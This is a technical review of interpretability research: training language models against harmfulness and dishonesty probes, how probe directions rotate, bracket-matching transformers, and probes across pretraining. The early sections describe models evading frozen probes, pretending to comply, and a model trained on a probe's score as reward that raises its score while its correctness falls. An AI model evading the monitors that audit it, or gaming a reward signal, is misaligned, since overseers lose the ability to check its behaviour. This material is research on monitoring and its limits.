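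Critics of training against interpretability tools warn that it may teach models to evade the tools used to audit them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents the new probes' accuracy as evidence that such training need not prevent later auditing. That seems right for auditing whether a text is harmful, if the auditor can fit a new probe. It's less clear for auditing what the model will do, because probes reached the same accuracy on models that produced very different amounts of harmful output.

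At most 1% of responses from the chosen, continuously updated checkpoints were explicit refusals. The models more often reinterpreted the request, pretended to comply without giving usable instructions, or produced repetitive or nearly empty text. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a conference abstract that seems to describe an earlier stage of the same work, mentions benign reinterpretations and changes of subject. In the later categorization, disrupted text made up a large share of responses, particularly on Mistral. StrongREJECT can score disrupted text as low as a helpful, safe answer, so the drop in harmful output does not necessarily mean the models answered safely.

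The low scores were also easy to reverse. The Llama model trained against 16 continuously updated probes had a harmfulness score of 0.09, which rose to 0.83 after further fine-tuning on 400 ordinary conversations. The same fine-tuning left the original Llama 3 8B Instruct almost unchanged, at 0.12. The probe-trained model had therefore kept the ability to write harmful answers.

In a parallel experiment on honesty, the experimenters trained Qwen3-14B against continuously updated dishonesty probes and measured how often its answers under pressure were consistent with the beliefs it stated elsewhere. The rate of consistent answers rose from 47% to 63% with linear probes and to 70% with the 16-probe detector. After training, new linear probes still separated honest from dishonest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. The responses stayed coherent, so broken text doesn't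 explain these results.

### How far the harmfulness direction turned

In the harmfulness runs, the updated linear probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from the original. The experimenters attribute this to the probes following a moving representation, but some of the angle may come from the fitting procedure, especially for probes retrained from scratch. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten toxicity probes to a single unchanged model, each on a different 500 examples. The average cosine between their weights was 0.25, or about 76 degrees. This is less of a concern for a continuously updated probe, which starts from its previous weights and is less likely to turn if the activations stay the same.

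Fel and colleagues instead tracked the difference between the class averages, which is usually more stable than probe weights. The direction of this difference turned by up to 62 degrees on Mistral and 58 degrees on Llama when they trained through a probe. It also turned by about 50 degrees in a Mistral run after which the original probe had an AUROC of 0.84. These runs differed mainly in how the harm score influenced training.

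### Using the score to choose between texts

In the 50-degree run, Fel and colleagues used the score as a reward. The model wrote several answers, a frozen copy of the original model scored them along its own harmfulness direction, and training made the low-scoring answers more likely. The score could only affect which texts the model was likely to write, whereas training on the loss described earlier can also lower a fixed text's score by changing its activations.

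Using the original probe as a reward on the current model's activations also kept the probe's AUROC at 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 in a run without any harm penalty. A further comparison isolated the cause. Adding the loss that acts directly on activations to a run in which the harm score affected only the model's choice of text lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each setting used only one random seed, but both models changed in the same direction.

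The reward from the frozen copy also reduced harmful output more. On one set of harmful requests, both models trained this way scored 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 when trained through the probe. But they also refused more safe prompts, 14% to 20% compared with 2% to 10%. With much longer training, they produced moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which still got low harm scores. So protecting the probe from direct pressure didn't make its score a good measure of usefulness.

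A second experiment by Fel and colleagues used three seeds and a different behavior. Qwen3.5-9B had to solve arithmetic puzzles without opening a file that contained the target number. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to open the file in every attempt. Penalizing a probe's score nearly eliminated this behavior, whether or not training could act directly on the activations. The original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training could act on the activations directly, and stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 when it could not. Newly fitted probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. The penalized models behaved almost identically, so the old probe's decline reflected the training method more than the behavior.

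Wehner and Fritz found a smaller difference of the same kind in Gemma-3-1B. In one method, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and they used a probe to pick the least and most toxic, then trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe kept an AUROC of 0.977. In the other method, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity score to the loss as a penalty. The probe used in training then had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same fine-tuning without the penalty, while retrained probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the scores fell but mostly kept their order. The penalty barely changed the model's behavior, with 35 toxic replies out of 100 instead of 38.

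Wehner and Fritz also report that choosing replies with a probe preserved detectability better than choosing them with a separate text classifier. After training with the classifier, retrained probes scored only 0.770, while older probes that had played no part in training scored 0.866 on the same model. A retrained linear probe could in principle have had the same weights as an older one, so 0.770 probably understates how much information was available. Only 11% of that model's replies were toxic, which may have left too few toxic examples to fit a good probe. The study used one seed, and Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether training removed toxic reasoning or only toxic output.

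### Testing whether the remaining encoding affects the output

Fel and colleagues also trained an image model to stop relying on a property that stayed readable. The model classified land birds and water birds, and in the training images the background always matched the type of bird. After ordinary training, the model was only 51.6% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. They then penalized how sensitive the model's output was to changes along the background direction, and worst-case accuracy rose to at least 93%. The original direction still detected the background with an AUROC near 1.

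When the penalty stayed on the original direction instead of being updated, the background information moved to a new direction. The model's output became insensitive to the old direction, but the background could still influence it through the new one. A causal test of a language model fine-tuned against a probe therefore needs to use the model's current harmfulness direction.

The closest test in the harmfulness experiments is a second round of abliteration, after probe training. It changed the harmfulness of the continuously updated checkpoints by only −0.03 to +0.07, but raised the original Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 0.09 to 0.76. This suggests that the new behavior doesn't depend on the usual refusal directions. But the procedure searches for the edit that leaves the fewest refusals, and these models rarely refused explicitly, so there were few refusals to remove. It also estimates its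 directions from prompts, while the harm probe is applied to answers. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the encoding found by a new probe still matters.

A more direct test would give the model the first few sentences of a harmless answer and measure the log-probability of continuing it minus that of changing the subject. The researcher would then replace the activations' component along the current harmfulness direction with the one from a harmful answer, at the same layer and over the answer's tokens. If the trained model uses this encoding to steer away from harmful text, the swap should make it more likely to change the subject. The original model might not respond this way, because it usually continued harmful answers.

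Running the same swap on the original model, the frozen-probe model and the updated-probe models would show whether training changed the encoding's effect. The researcher would also need to run both of the usual controls, swapping the whole activation and swapping along random directions of matched size. Using continuations that stay on topic but differ in harmfulness would help distinguish a specific response to harm from a general tendency to change the subject.

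Such a test must be run after training, because optimization might also make a model respond to a direction it previously ignored. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) offer preliminary evidence for this. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to solve arithmetic puzzles and fitted a probe that predicted correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. Pushing activations along the probe's direction changed accuracy by between −7 and +2 percentage points relative to pushing them along a random direction.

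The probe's score then served as the only reward for 100 training steps. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct solutions fell from 57% to 32%. After training, pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than pushing them in a random direction, at one of the three strengths tested. Pushing along a different correctness direction, which training hadn't targeted, gave no such advantage.

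Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training had made the probe's direction partly causal. But accuracy with a push along that direction was 25.3%, barely above the 23.7% without any intervention. The 8.3-point gap between the probe push and the random push arose mostly because the random push lowered accuracy to 17.0%. With about 100 problems, the standard error of that gap is roughly 6 points, and at the highest strength the probe direction did worse than the random one. A larger test with many random directions would be needed to establish that the model had started to use the probe's direction.

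## Nesting depth in bracket-matching transformers

In bracket matching, a short program can compute every quantity the right answer might depend on. Nobody can make a complete list like that for a language model's refusals, so it's hard to say which encoded properties they ought to depend on. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to match brackets and compared what probes could read from the models with what the models needed. They conclude that the models encode nesting depth but don't use it for prediction, though their experiments support a narrower claim.

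### The task and the model

The training data are balanced strings of brackets, called a Dyck language. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. In the string `([]{})`, the relevant quantities are:

| Token | Depth after the token | Most recent unclosed bracket | Distance back to the matching bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | – |
| `[` | 2 | `[` | – |
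| `]` | 1 | `(` | 1 |
| `{` | 2 | `{` | – |
| `}` | 1 | `(` | 1 |
| `)` | 0 | none | 5 |

After the first five tokens, the only closing bracket allowed is `)`. To work this out, the model has to identify the type of the most recent unclosed bracket. Knowing that the depth is 1 isn't enough, because `[()` also has depth 1 but needs `]`.

The base model has two layers, activations with 64 entries and about 135,000 weights. Each layer has one attention head, which lets a position take in a weighted average of information from earlier positions. Sharma and colleagues trained it on strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. They also trained four harder variants, with up to 40 types and a maximum depth of 18. Their main measure is long-distance accuracy, which is the accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their match.

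A ridge regression predicted depth from the final layer's activations. A second probe predicted distances between tokens in the tree that the nested brackets form, which is a different measure from the distance in the table. The measure for the most recent unclosed bracket was the amount of attention the second layer gives it, which required no fitting.

### Three curves that level off together

In the base model, task accuracy, the depth probe's correlation with true depth, and attention to the matching bracket all stabilized by about step 5,000 of 500,000. At the end of training, the depth correlation was 0.67. The second layer put at least 98% of its attention on the matching bracket, compared with about 1.3% under uniform attention.

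At least two explanations fit these curves. The first layer might compute depth and the second might use it to find the matching bracket, in which case accuracy depends on the model encoding depth. Or the second layer might find the bracket some other way, and depth might be readable only because it's easy to compute. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes that depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read it from any activation that contains those counts. Even if depth had become readable well before accuracy rose, the second explanation would still be possible.

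A flat accuracy curve can also hide later changes. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer, one-head models on the same kind of strings. The models soon matched brackets perfectly on strings like those in training, but took longer to reach near-perfect accuracy on new nesting patterns.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the probes on different strings from those used to fit them, apparently fitting them on short or shallow strings and testing them on long or deep ones. The depth correlation fell to 0.18 for long strings and 0.38 for deep ones, while the model's accuracy stayed at 0.994 or higher. A probe fitted on shallow strings may miss directions that the model uses only for greater depths, so the drop in correlation doesn't show that the model manages without depth. Friedman and colleagues suspected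 that their models had such directions. This is the frozen-probe problem with a change of inputs instead of a change of checkpoint.

### What the interventions changed

| Intervention | Models | Change in long-distance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the depth direction | Harder variants | 0 |
| Remove two distance dimensions | Base | 0 |
| Remove two random dimensions | Base | −0.197 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | Harder variants | −0.967 |
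| Block attention to a random position | Harder variants | −0.014 |

The depth correlation of 0.67 comes from the base model, while the zero effect comes from the harder variants. This strengthens the contrast a little, because the probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance in depth on the harder variants, compared with 44% on the base model.

Blocking attention to the matching bracket reduced the models' accuracy on closing brackets to roughly chance. With 20 bracket types, chance is 5%, and the 20-type variant's accuracy dropped to 4.6%. With 40 types, chance is 2.5%, and the two 40-type variants dropped to 2.2% and 2.7%. So practically all the information these models had about the type of a distant bracket came through this connection.

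The patching results are consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original activation at the position of that prediction. Restoring it before the second layer's attention fixed essentially none of the errors, while restoring it afterwards fixed all of them. As they point out, the architecture guarantees the second result, because no other position can affect the prediction after the last attention step. The first result shows that the bracket's type hadn't reached that position before the second layer's attention. The experiment doesn't test whether the model needs nesting depth to find the bracket, because changing a bracket's type doesn't change the depth anywhere in the string.

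### How much the null result for depth shows

Ablation also had little effect in a case where the model must use the information. A probe for the type of the most recent unclosed bracket was 100% accurate on the residual stream, but removing the direction it found did far less damage than blocking attention. Attention affects the prediction only through what it adds to the residual stream, so the final activation must contain the type, and the output layer must use it. This rules out Sharma and colleagues' interpretation that the model uses the type in the attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. Telling 20 types apart takes many directions, so removing one or a few probably left most of the information in place, and the same could be true of depth.

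Jiang shows how to check for this by fitting a new probe after the ablation. A small transformer trained to output the depth itself lost nearly a third of its accuracy when the probe's direction was removed, yet a new probe still read depth perfectly. Across several architectures and tasks, 58 of 60 refitted probes scored within 0.02 of the original. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, up to a fixed number. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when random subspaces of the same size were removed. Models trained to output depth obviously need it, so we can't tell from these results whether bracket matching needs it too. But Sharma and colleagues report no refitted probes, so depth may also have stayed readable after their ablation.

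The distance results raise a different problem. The random subspaces, which served only as a control, did more damage than the probed ones:

| Dimensions removed | Change, distance subspace | Change, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.000 | −0.197 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |
| 64 | −0.931 | −0.959 |

At low ranks, the distance subspace evidently contains less of what the output layer needs than a random subspace does. This may be because the activations barely vary along it. Two random dimensions out of 64 contain about 3% of an activation's squared length on average, but Sharma and colleagues don't report the share for the distance subspace. Jiang found a similar case in Mamba, a non-transformer language model. The probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and removing it reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing a larger subspace eliminated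 almost all of the accuracy.

The gap of 0.028 in the last row is not evidence for or against distance. The activations have only 64 dimensions, so removing 64 deletes the whole activation whether the subspace is probed or random, and the two interventions should have the same effect. Sharma and colleagues treat the row as further evidence against distance because removing the probed subspace still does slightly less damage than removing the random one.

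### Which output depends on depth

Long-distance accuracy apparently measures only whether the model chooses the right type of closing bracket. At most positions an opening bracket could also come next, so no model could get near 100% if opening brackets counted as competing answers. Depth at the final layer would be more useful for other predictions, such as whether the string can end (depth 0) or whether the next token must be a closing bracket (maximum depth). A model could lose the ability to make both of these predictions without losing any long-distance accuracy.

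Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, measured an output of this kind. The strings interleave several independent bracket sequences, each with its own type of bracket, and a one-layer transformer predicts every bracket that could legally come next. A closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth for its type is above zero. Singh removed the main direction of a depth probe from the final activations and passed the result to the output layer. The share of strings with every prediction correct fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. This measure exaggerates the damage because one error makes the whole string count as wrong, and accuracy at individual positions fell less. Still, the output depended heavily on a single depth direction in the final activations, where Sharma and colleagues probed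 for depth.

### Depth as a way to find the bracket

The model could also use depth earlier, to decide where to attend. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) describes a hand-constructed two-layer transformer that does this. The first layer counts depth, and the second attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as the current position. For example, after `([]{}` the depth is 1. The brackets `[` and `{` both opened at depth 2, so the second layer attends to `(`.

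Friedman and colleagues found that trained models resembled this construction. The first layer attended broadly and treated opening and closing brackets oppositely, as a depth counter would. How much one position attends to another depends on the dot products of vectors called queries and keys, and in the second layer the directions of these vectors varied with depth. This evidence comes mostly from simplified versions of the vectors, which Friedman and colleagues warn can mislead. Reducing the queries and keys to four dimensions preserved nearly all predictions on familiar strings but not on new nesting patterns.

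If Sharma and colleagues' models work the same way, removing depth from the final layer's activations happens too late to test whether the models use depth to find the bracket. By then the second layer has found it and copied its type. If the models need depth only to find the bracket, the ablation would have no effect on long-distance accuracy.

One of their appendices supports this possibility. They mapped directions aligned with a probe into the second layer's queries and keys and removed them there. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.778 when they removed eight dimensions and by 0.890 when they removed 32. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also reduced it strongly. They conclude that the probed directions help determine where the model attends. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim that the model doesn't use the information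 these probes decode.

However, they report no random subspaces for this test, and random subspaces did a lot of damage in the residual stream. The number of dimensions also suggests that the directions came from the distance probe, since a regression on depth gives only one direction. They fitted the probes to the final layer's activations, but the second layer computes its queries and keys from the first layer's output, where the same directions may encode something else. The result is a good reason to test depth at that earlier point, but it doesn't establish that the model uses depth there.

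"Not used" here therefore means only that the output layer can choose a closing bracket's type without the particular depth and distance directions that Sharma and colleagues removed.

### Other solutions and the agreement task

One additional training run learned a different solution, reaching similar long-distance accuracy with specialized attention in the first layer. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that even uniform attention can be enough for this kind of task, so a model can solve it without attending sharply to the matching bracket. Researchers who follow one attention connection through training may therefore need to check both layers.

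Sharma and colleagues repeated parts of the study with subject–verb agreement, using template sentences. In a sentence beginning "The key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key", not the nearer "cabinets". Four models with the same architecture were at least 99.2% accurate with up to three distracting nouns. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb position to the subject lowered accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to roughly chance. The fourth also used the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked this attention in both layers. Patching again located the critical step in the second layer's attention.

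They describe this as a replication of all three of their findings, including that probes can decode information the model doesn't need. But they report no ablation of the residual stream on this task. Probes decode whether the subject is singular or plural with at least 99% accuracy, and the model needs that information to choose the verb. A probe for the number of distracting nouns in a sentence did poorly on sentences unlike those used to fit it. The replication supports the finding about attention, but it doesn't test whether the model ignores something it encodes.

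### What happened during training

All the reported interventions were on trained models, not intermediate checkpoints. The time course comes from the base model, whereas the depth ablation comes from the harder variants, which took 50,000 to 150,000 steps to pass 99% accuracy. The study therefore can't show that a model used depth early in training and later stopped. It shows that depth could be decoded, without demonstrating that the model needed it.

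A better test would be to change the depth encoded in the first layer's output and check whether attention moves to the predicted bracket. After `([]{`, the depth is 2 and the model should attend to `{`. Suppose a researcher replaces the depth encoding at that position with one from a position at depth 1. If the second layer matches depths, its attention should move to `(`, and the predicted closing bracket should change from `}` to `)`. Repeating the swap at checkpoints before and after step 5,000 would show when the base model began to rely on depth and whether it continued to.

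## Harmfulness, moral and grammatical features during pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict general text. A retrained probe often comes close to its highest score within the first few percent of this stage, or even before it starts, and its score then barely changes. To study what happens afterwards, researchers have made the probe's test harder, measured how much noise the probe tolerates, or tracked which internal features affect the model's output.

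### Harmfulness directions in OLMo

Maruyama and Pace's harmfulness probes for OLMo had an AUROC of about 0.9 near random initialization. They followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints, from step 0 to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint, they computed a new probe direction, the difference between the average layer-15 activations on harmful BeaverTails prompts and harmless Alpaca prompts, so this is a retrained probe. They suspected that the early score came from the prompts' wording, and tested this by changing the test prompts without refitting the directions.

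| Test prompts | AUROC near initialization |
|---|---|
| Original | About 0.9 or higher |
| Reworded by a language model to avoid the training vocabulary | 0.6 to 0.8 for some kinds of harm, near the maximum for violence and privacy |
| Harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | High at some early checkpoints |
| Harmful prompts and copies with the harmful content replaced | Near chance |
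| Harmful prompts and paraphrases of those copies | High again at some early checkpoints |

An untrained network can't recognize a privacy violation, so some surface cue must have survived the rewording. Length and punctuation are two candidates, because the rewording instructions required the harmful prompts to keep the average length and the punctuation of the training prompts. The last two rows suggest that sentence structure is another. The untrained model scored near chance when each harmless prompt had the same structure as a harmful one, and paraphrasing the harmless prompts raised the early scores again.

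On the structure-matched pairs, AUROC rose more steadily during training. This is better evidence of learning, but the requests in each pair still differ in their words. At initialization every word has an arbitrary vector, so a direction computed from BeaverTails doesn't generalize to new words. Later in training, words such as "malware" and "poison" have related vectors, and a direction that responds to such words would get a high AUROC even if the model didn't represent which requests are harmful.

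Maruyama and Pace also recomputed the direction 20 times with shuffled labels, much as in a control task, and scored it on correctly labeled prompts. The average AUROC was 0.51, but at later checkpoints individual runs could score well above or below chance. A random split leaves slightly more harmful prompts in one group, and once the model separates the two datasets widely, that surplus can align the direction with the real difference. Late scores therefore need to be compared with the spread of the shuffled runs as well as with 0.5.

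They then froze directions from several checkpoints and applied each one to all the other checkpoints. The direction from step 0 did poorly on early checkpoints but gradually reached a high AUROC on later ones, although a network with random weights can't have learned anything about harm. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but worked less well after chat training. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and chat checkpoints, even though the first round of chat training turned the harmfulness direction more than any other transition did.

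Maruyama and Pace suggest that a stable, reusable direction forms around the middle of pretraining. But this comparison used the original test prompts, so the stable direction may encode only the surface cues. Repeating the comparison on the structure-matched pairs would help show whether it does.

### Steering the finished model with old directions

Maruyama and Pace also steered the finished chat model with directions from six checkpoints. They added between −2 and 2 times each direction to the activations at one layer, with positive multiples pushing toward harm. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal or incoherent. About half of the prompts were harmful, and without steering the model refused about 31% of all prompts.

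Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the answers incoherent, and scaling the directions to the size of the activations didn't give reliable control over refusals. From about step 100,000, small pushes changed the refusal rate predictably. Directions from the chat checkpoints had much stronger effects.

This doesn't show when the model started to use harmfulness, because each direction steered the finished model and not the checkpoint it came from. An early checkpoint might have used its own direction, which later training then rotated. Conversely, a direction from step 100,000 may affect refusals in the chat model even if the model didn't use it at that step. Finding out would require steering the intermediate checkpoints, as Xun did in the Pythia models, where researchers have also steered in-context bindings. Refusal would be a poor output to measure, since a model in the middle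 of pretraining hasn't been trained to refuse. The probability of a disapproving continuation might work better.

In the chat model, pushing toward harm sometimes raised refusals to nearly 100%, but pushing toward harmlessness lowered them only modestly. Adding the chat model's own direction at a multiple of −1 moves the average harmful activation to the average harmless one, so it should have removed most refusals if they depended only on this difference. Maruyama and Pace conclude that harmfulness is one of several inputs to refusal, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. But Maruyama and Pace report no random directions for comparison, so we don't know how much of the rise in refusals was specific to harm.

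### How much noise a moral probe tolerates

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) kept the easy test but measured fragility as well as accuracy. It used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, and trained new linear probes at each to separate sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". The probes' accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 94% by step 4,000 and was 95% at step 36,000.

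To measure fragility, Reblitz-Richardson adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each entry of the test activations, then measures the same probe's accuracy on them. The critical noise σ* is the smallest σ, on a grid from 0.1 to 100, at which accuracy falls below 60%. A low σ* means the encoding is fragile.

The two-dimensional example shows why σ* can keep changing when accuracy can't. At the original checkpoint, the class centers are 2 units from the threshold and the noise along the probe has a standard deviation of 1. With the added noise, accuracy is

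Φ(2/√(1 + σ²))

Accuracy falls to 0.6 at a critical noise level of σ ≈ 7.8. If training moves the centers to 4 units from the threshold, accuracy without added noise can only rise from 0.977 to almost 1, but the critical noise level doubles to about 15.8.

The critical noise also depends on the size of the activations. If training halves every activation, including its original noise, the classes remain as distinct as before and accuracy stays at 0.977, but the critical noise drops to 3.9.

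The apparent decline in critical noise during training came mostly from the scale of the activations. The average fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 by step 36,000, a change that did not show up in accuracy. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a common size at every checkpoint and retrained the probes, the average instead rose from 13.8 to 15.0 over the same period. Rescaling also shrank the difference between layers at step 36,000, where later layers had seemed to tolerate about seven times as much noise as early ones, to a factor of about two.

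Reblitz-Richardson concludes that scale distorts only comparisons between layers, and recommends the unscaled measure for comparing checkpoints at one layer. The rescaled results don't support this advice. Rescaling removes the decline over training, which could only happen if the activations also changed size between checkpoints.

A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that fragility can differ when accuracy does not. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint separately on fables and fairy tales, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on text by Darwin. The probes' best accuracy afterwards was 74% to 75% all three times. The critical noise σ*, computed with rescaled activations and a formula instead of a grid, was 1.37 after the moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 after the other two. The difference between the moral statements and the stories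 was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91. This result is marginal and comes from a single fine-tuning run per corpus.

### A moral probe that starts at chance

Reblitz-Richardson also built a harder test, with 200 pairs of sentences in which the same action is moral or immoral depending on another word. For example, someone lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother. Each pair differed in the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. A probe fitted on three of these four types had to classify the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with them.

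At initialization, these probes scored 55%, close to chance. They reached 67% by step 2,000, 78% by step 5,000 and about 82% by step 9,000, then stayed there. In the fully trained model they scored 85%, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only counts of the words in each sentence. With a suitable test, a retrained probe's curve can show learning that was not visible with the easier test, although this one still leveled off within the first quarter of the steps studied.

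Word choice is a simpler explanation for part of the transfer between types, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as proof that the model derives moral value from context. Many of the moral sentences contain a more positive word than their immoral counterparts, such as "protect", "safe" or "innocent" instead of "humiliate", "hurt" or "guilty". Word counts don't capture the relation between "protect" and "safe", but a trained model's word vectors probably do. Other pairs don't follow this pattern, such as giving bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. A probe on the model's own word vectors, before any layer has combined them, would be a better baseline than word counts.

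### Why fragility measures encoding

The fragility test adds noise only to saved activations, which the model's later layers never process, so it can't show whether those layers use the property. In the two-dimensional example, turning the readout g from (1, 0) to (0, 1) reduces the swing from 4 to 0 while the critical noise stays at 7.8. Reblitz-Richardson also interprets fragility as a measure of encoding, sensitive to how widely the classes are separated and how many directions carry the difference.

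An appendix reports a causal tracing test of whether the model uses the moral information it encodes. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that copies activations from a clean run into a run on corrupted input. In Olmo 3 7B, the average effect on the output grew from 0.01 at step 0 to 7.84 at step 705,000 and 7.95 at step 1.41 million. At the last checkpoint, the effect was largest at layer 0, while the probes did best around the middle layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model may store moral information in the middle layers and use it in the early ones, but treats this as exploratory because the tracing had no control to show whether the effect was specific to moral content. Copying activations at layer 0 may simply restore the words themselves, which would help with almost any prediction.

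### Probe subspaces that keep moving

In a 2023 study of BERT, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probe directions kept changing after scores leveled off. To measure the change, they treated each probe as a subspace with one dimension per class and computed the principal angles between the subspaces of neighboring checkpoints. The subspaces turned by around 45 degrees per checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when scores were climbing fastest, and still turned by 5 to 20 degrees at the end. The late checkpoints were many more training steps apart, so the change per step fell by more than the change per checkpoint.

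Some of the movement may come from refitting the probes. Subspaces from different random seeds were more than 80 degrees apart, although the probes found the information at similar depths. The angle can therefore be large even between models that perform equally well. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues call their study correlational and recommend targeted interventions as a follow-up.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

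Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) did measure effects on the output in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They studied subject–verb agreement and found the early plateau in the model's own accuracy rather than a probe's. Pythia-1B chose the correct verb form about half the time after training on 128 million tokens and more than 90% of the time after 4 billion, then stayed at that level up to 286 billion.

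A sparse autoencoder could split each checkpoint's activations into features, but separate autoencoders would produce separate lists of features with no way to match them. Bayazit and colleagues instead used a crosscoder, which fits one list to several checkpoints at once. They ran the same text through three checkpoints and, for every token, took the activation x_c from the middle layer of each checkpoint c. The crosscoder combines these into a single list of feature strengths:

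f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

Here E_c is a matrix fitted for checkpoint c, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation from the same f:

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Column i of D_c is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. A feature therefore has one strength for each token but a separate direction at each checkpoint, so it can rotate during training and remain the same feature. Fitting minimizes the squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty on each feature's contribution:

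Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖D_c,i‖

Because of the penalty, only about 215 of the 16,384 features were active on a typical token for Pythia.

### The Relative Indirect Effect

To find out which features matter for agreement, Bayazit and colleagues compare the probabilities of a wrong and a correct next word:

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct)

A feature's indirect effect (IE) is the increase in m when its strength is set to zero. If m is −2 normally and −1.5 without the feature, the IE is 0.5, and the feature was helping the model choose the correct form. Running this ablation for every feature would be slow, so they estimated the IEs from gradients. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) of a feature at checkpoint c is then its share of the total:

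RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

The sum runs over all the checkpoints being compared. For example, IEs of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 give shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Bayazit and colleagues labeled the most important features by reading the texts that activated them most, and the annotators didn't see the RelIE values. The table gives some of the features for Pythia after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
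|---|---|---|---|
| Word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and fragments tended to matter early, and broader grammatical features later. The features in the last two rows gained most of their importance after accuracy had leveled off, while the compound-noun feature lost all of its importance in the same period. Among the 100 features with the largest effects, many mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but some clusters mattered at only one. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend over a longer period, with new grammatical features appearing up to 3 trillion tokens.

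Early in pretraining, features in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, often responded to one language, while later features often responded to several. The model was about equally accurate at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but the languages shared more of their ten most important features at the later checkpoint. This increase was mainly among languages written in Latin script. Most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from features for punctuation and parentheses.

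The gradient estimates seem reliable for comparing checkpoints. When Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features for each type of agreement, one at a time, the ratio of the effects at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with RelIE in both Pythia and OLMo. The size of a feature's direction at each checkpoint predicted the ratio less well, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.84.

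RelIE ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets a share of 0.5 at each. It also doesn't put the checkpoints on a common scale, so a larger share at the last checkpoint may reflect a general increase in the model's log-probability differences. The crosscoder was least accurate on the last Pythia checkpoint. Replacing that checkpoint's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.54, compared with 0.03 and 0.16 for the earlier two, so the crosscoder may have missed features that matter late in training.

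### When two features count as the same one

The crosscoder treats directions at two checkpoints as the same feature if a single list of strengths helps to reconstruct both. This assumes that features active on the same text are the same. The fit doesn't require the directions to be similar or later layers to use them in the same way. Suppose an early checkpoint has a feature for words ending in "-ists" and a later one has a feature for plural nouns for people. Both are active on "scientists", so the crosscoder might merge them and show one feature persisting when the model had replaced the first with the second. Bayazit and colleagues warn that it is easy to mistake features for stable concepts.

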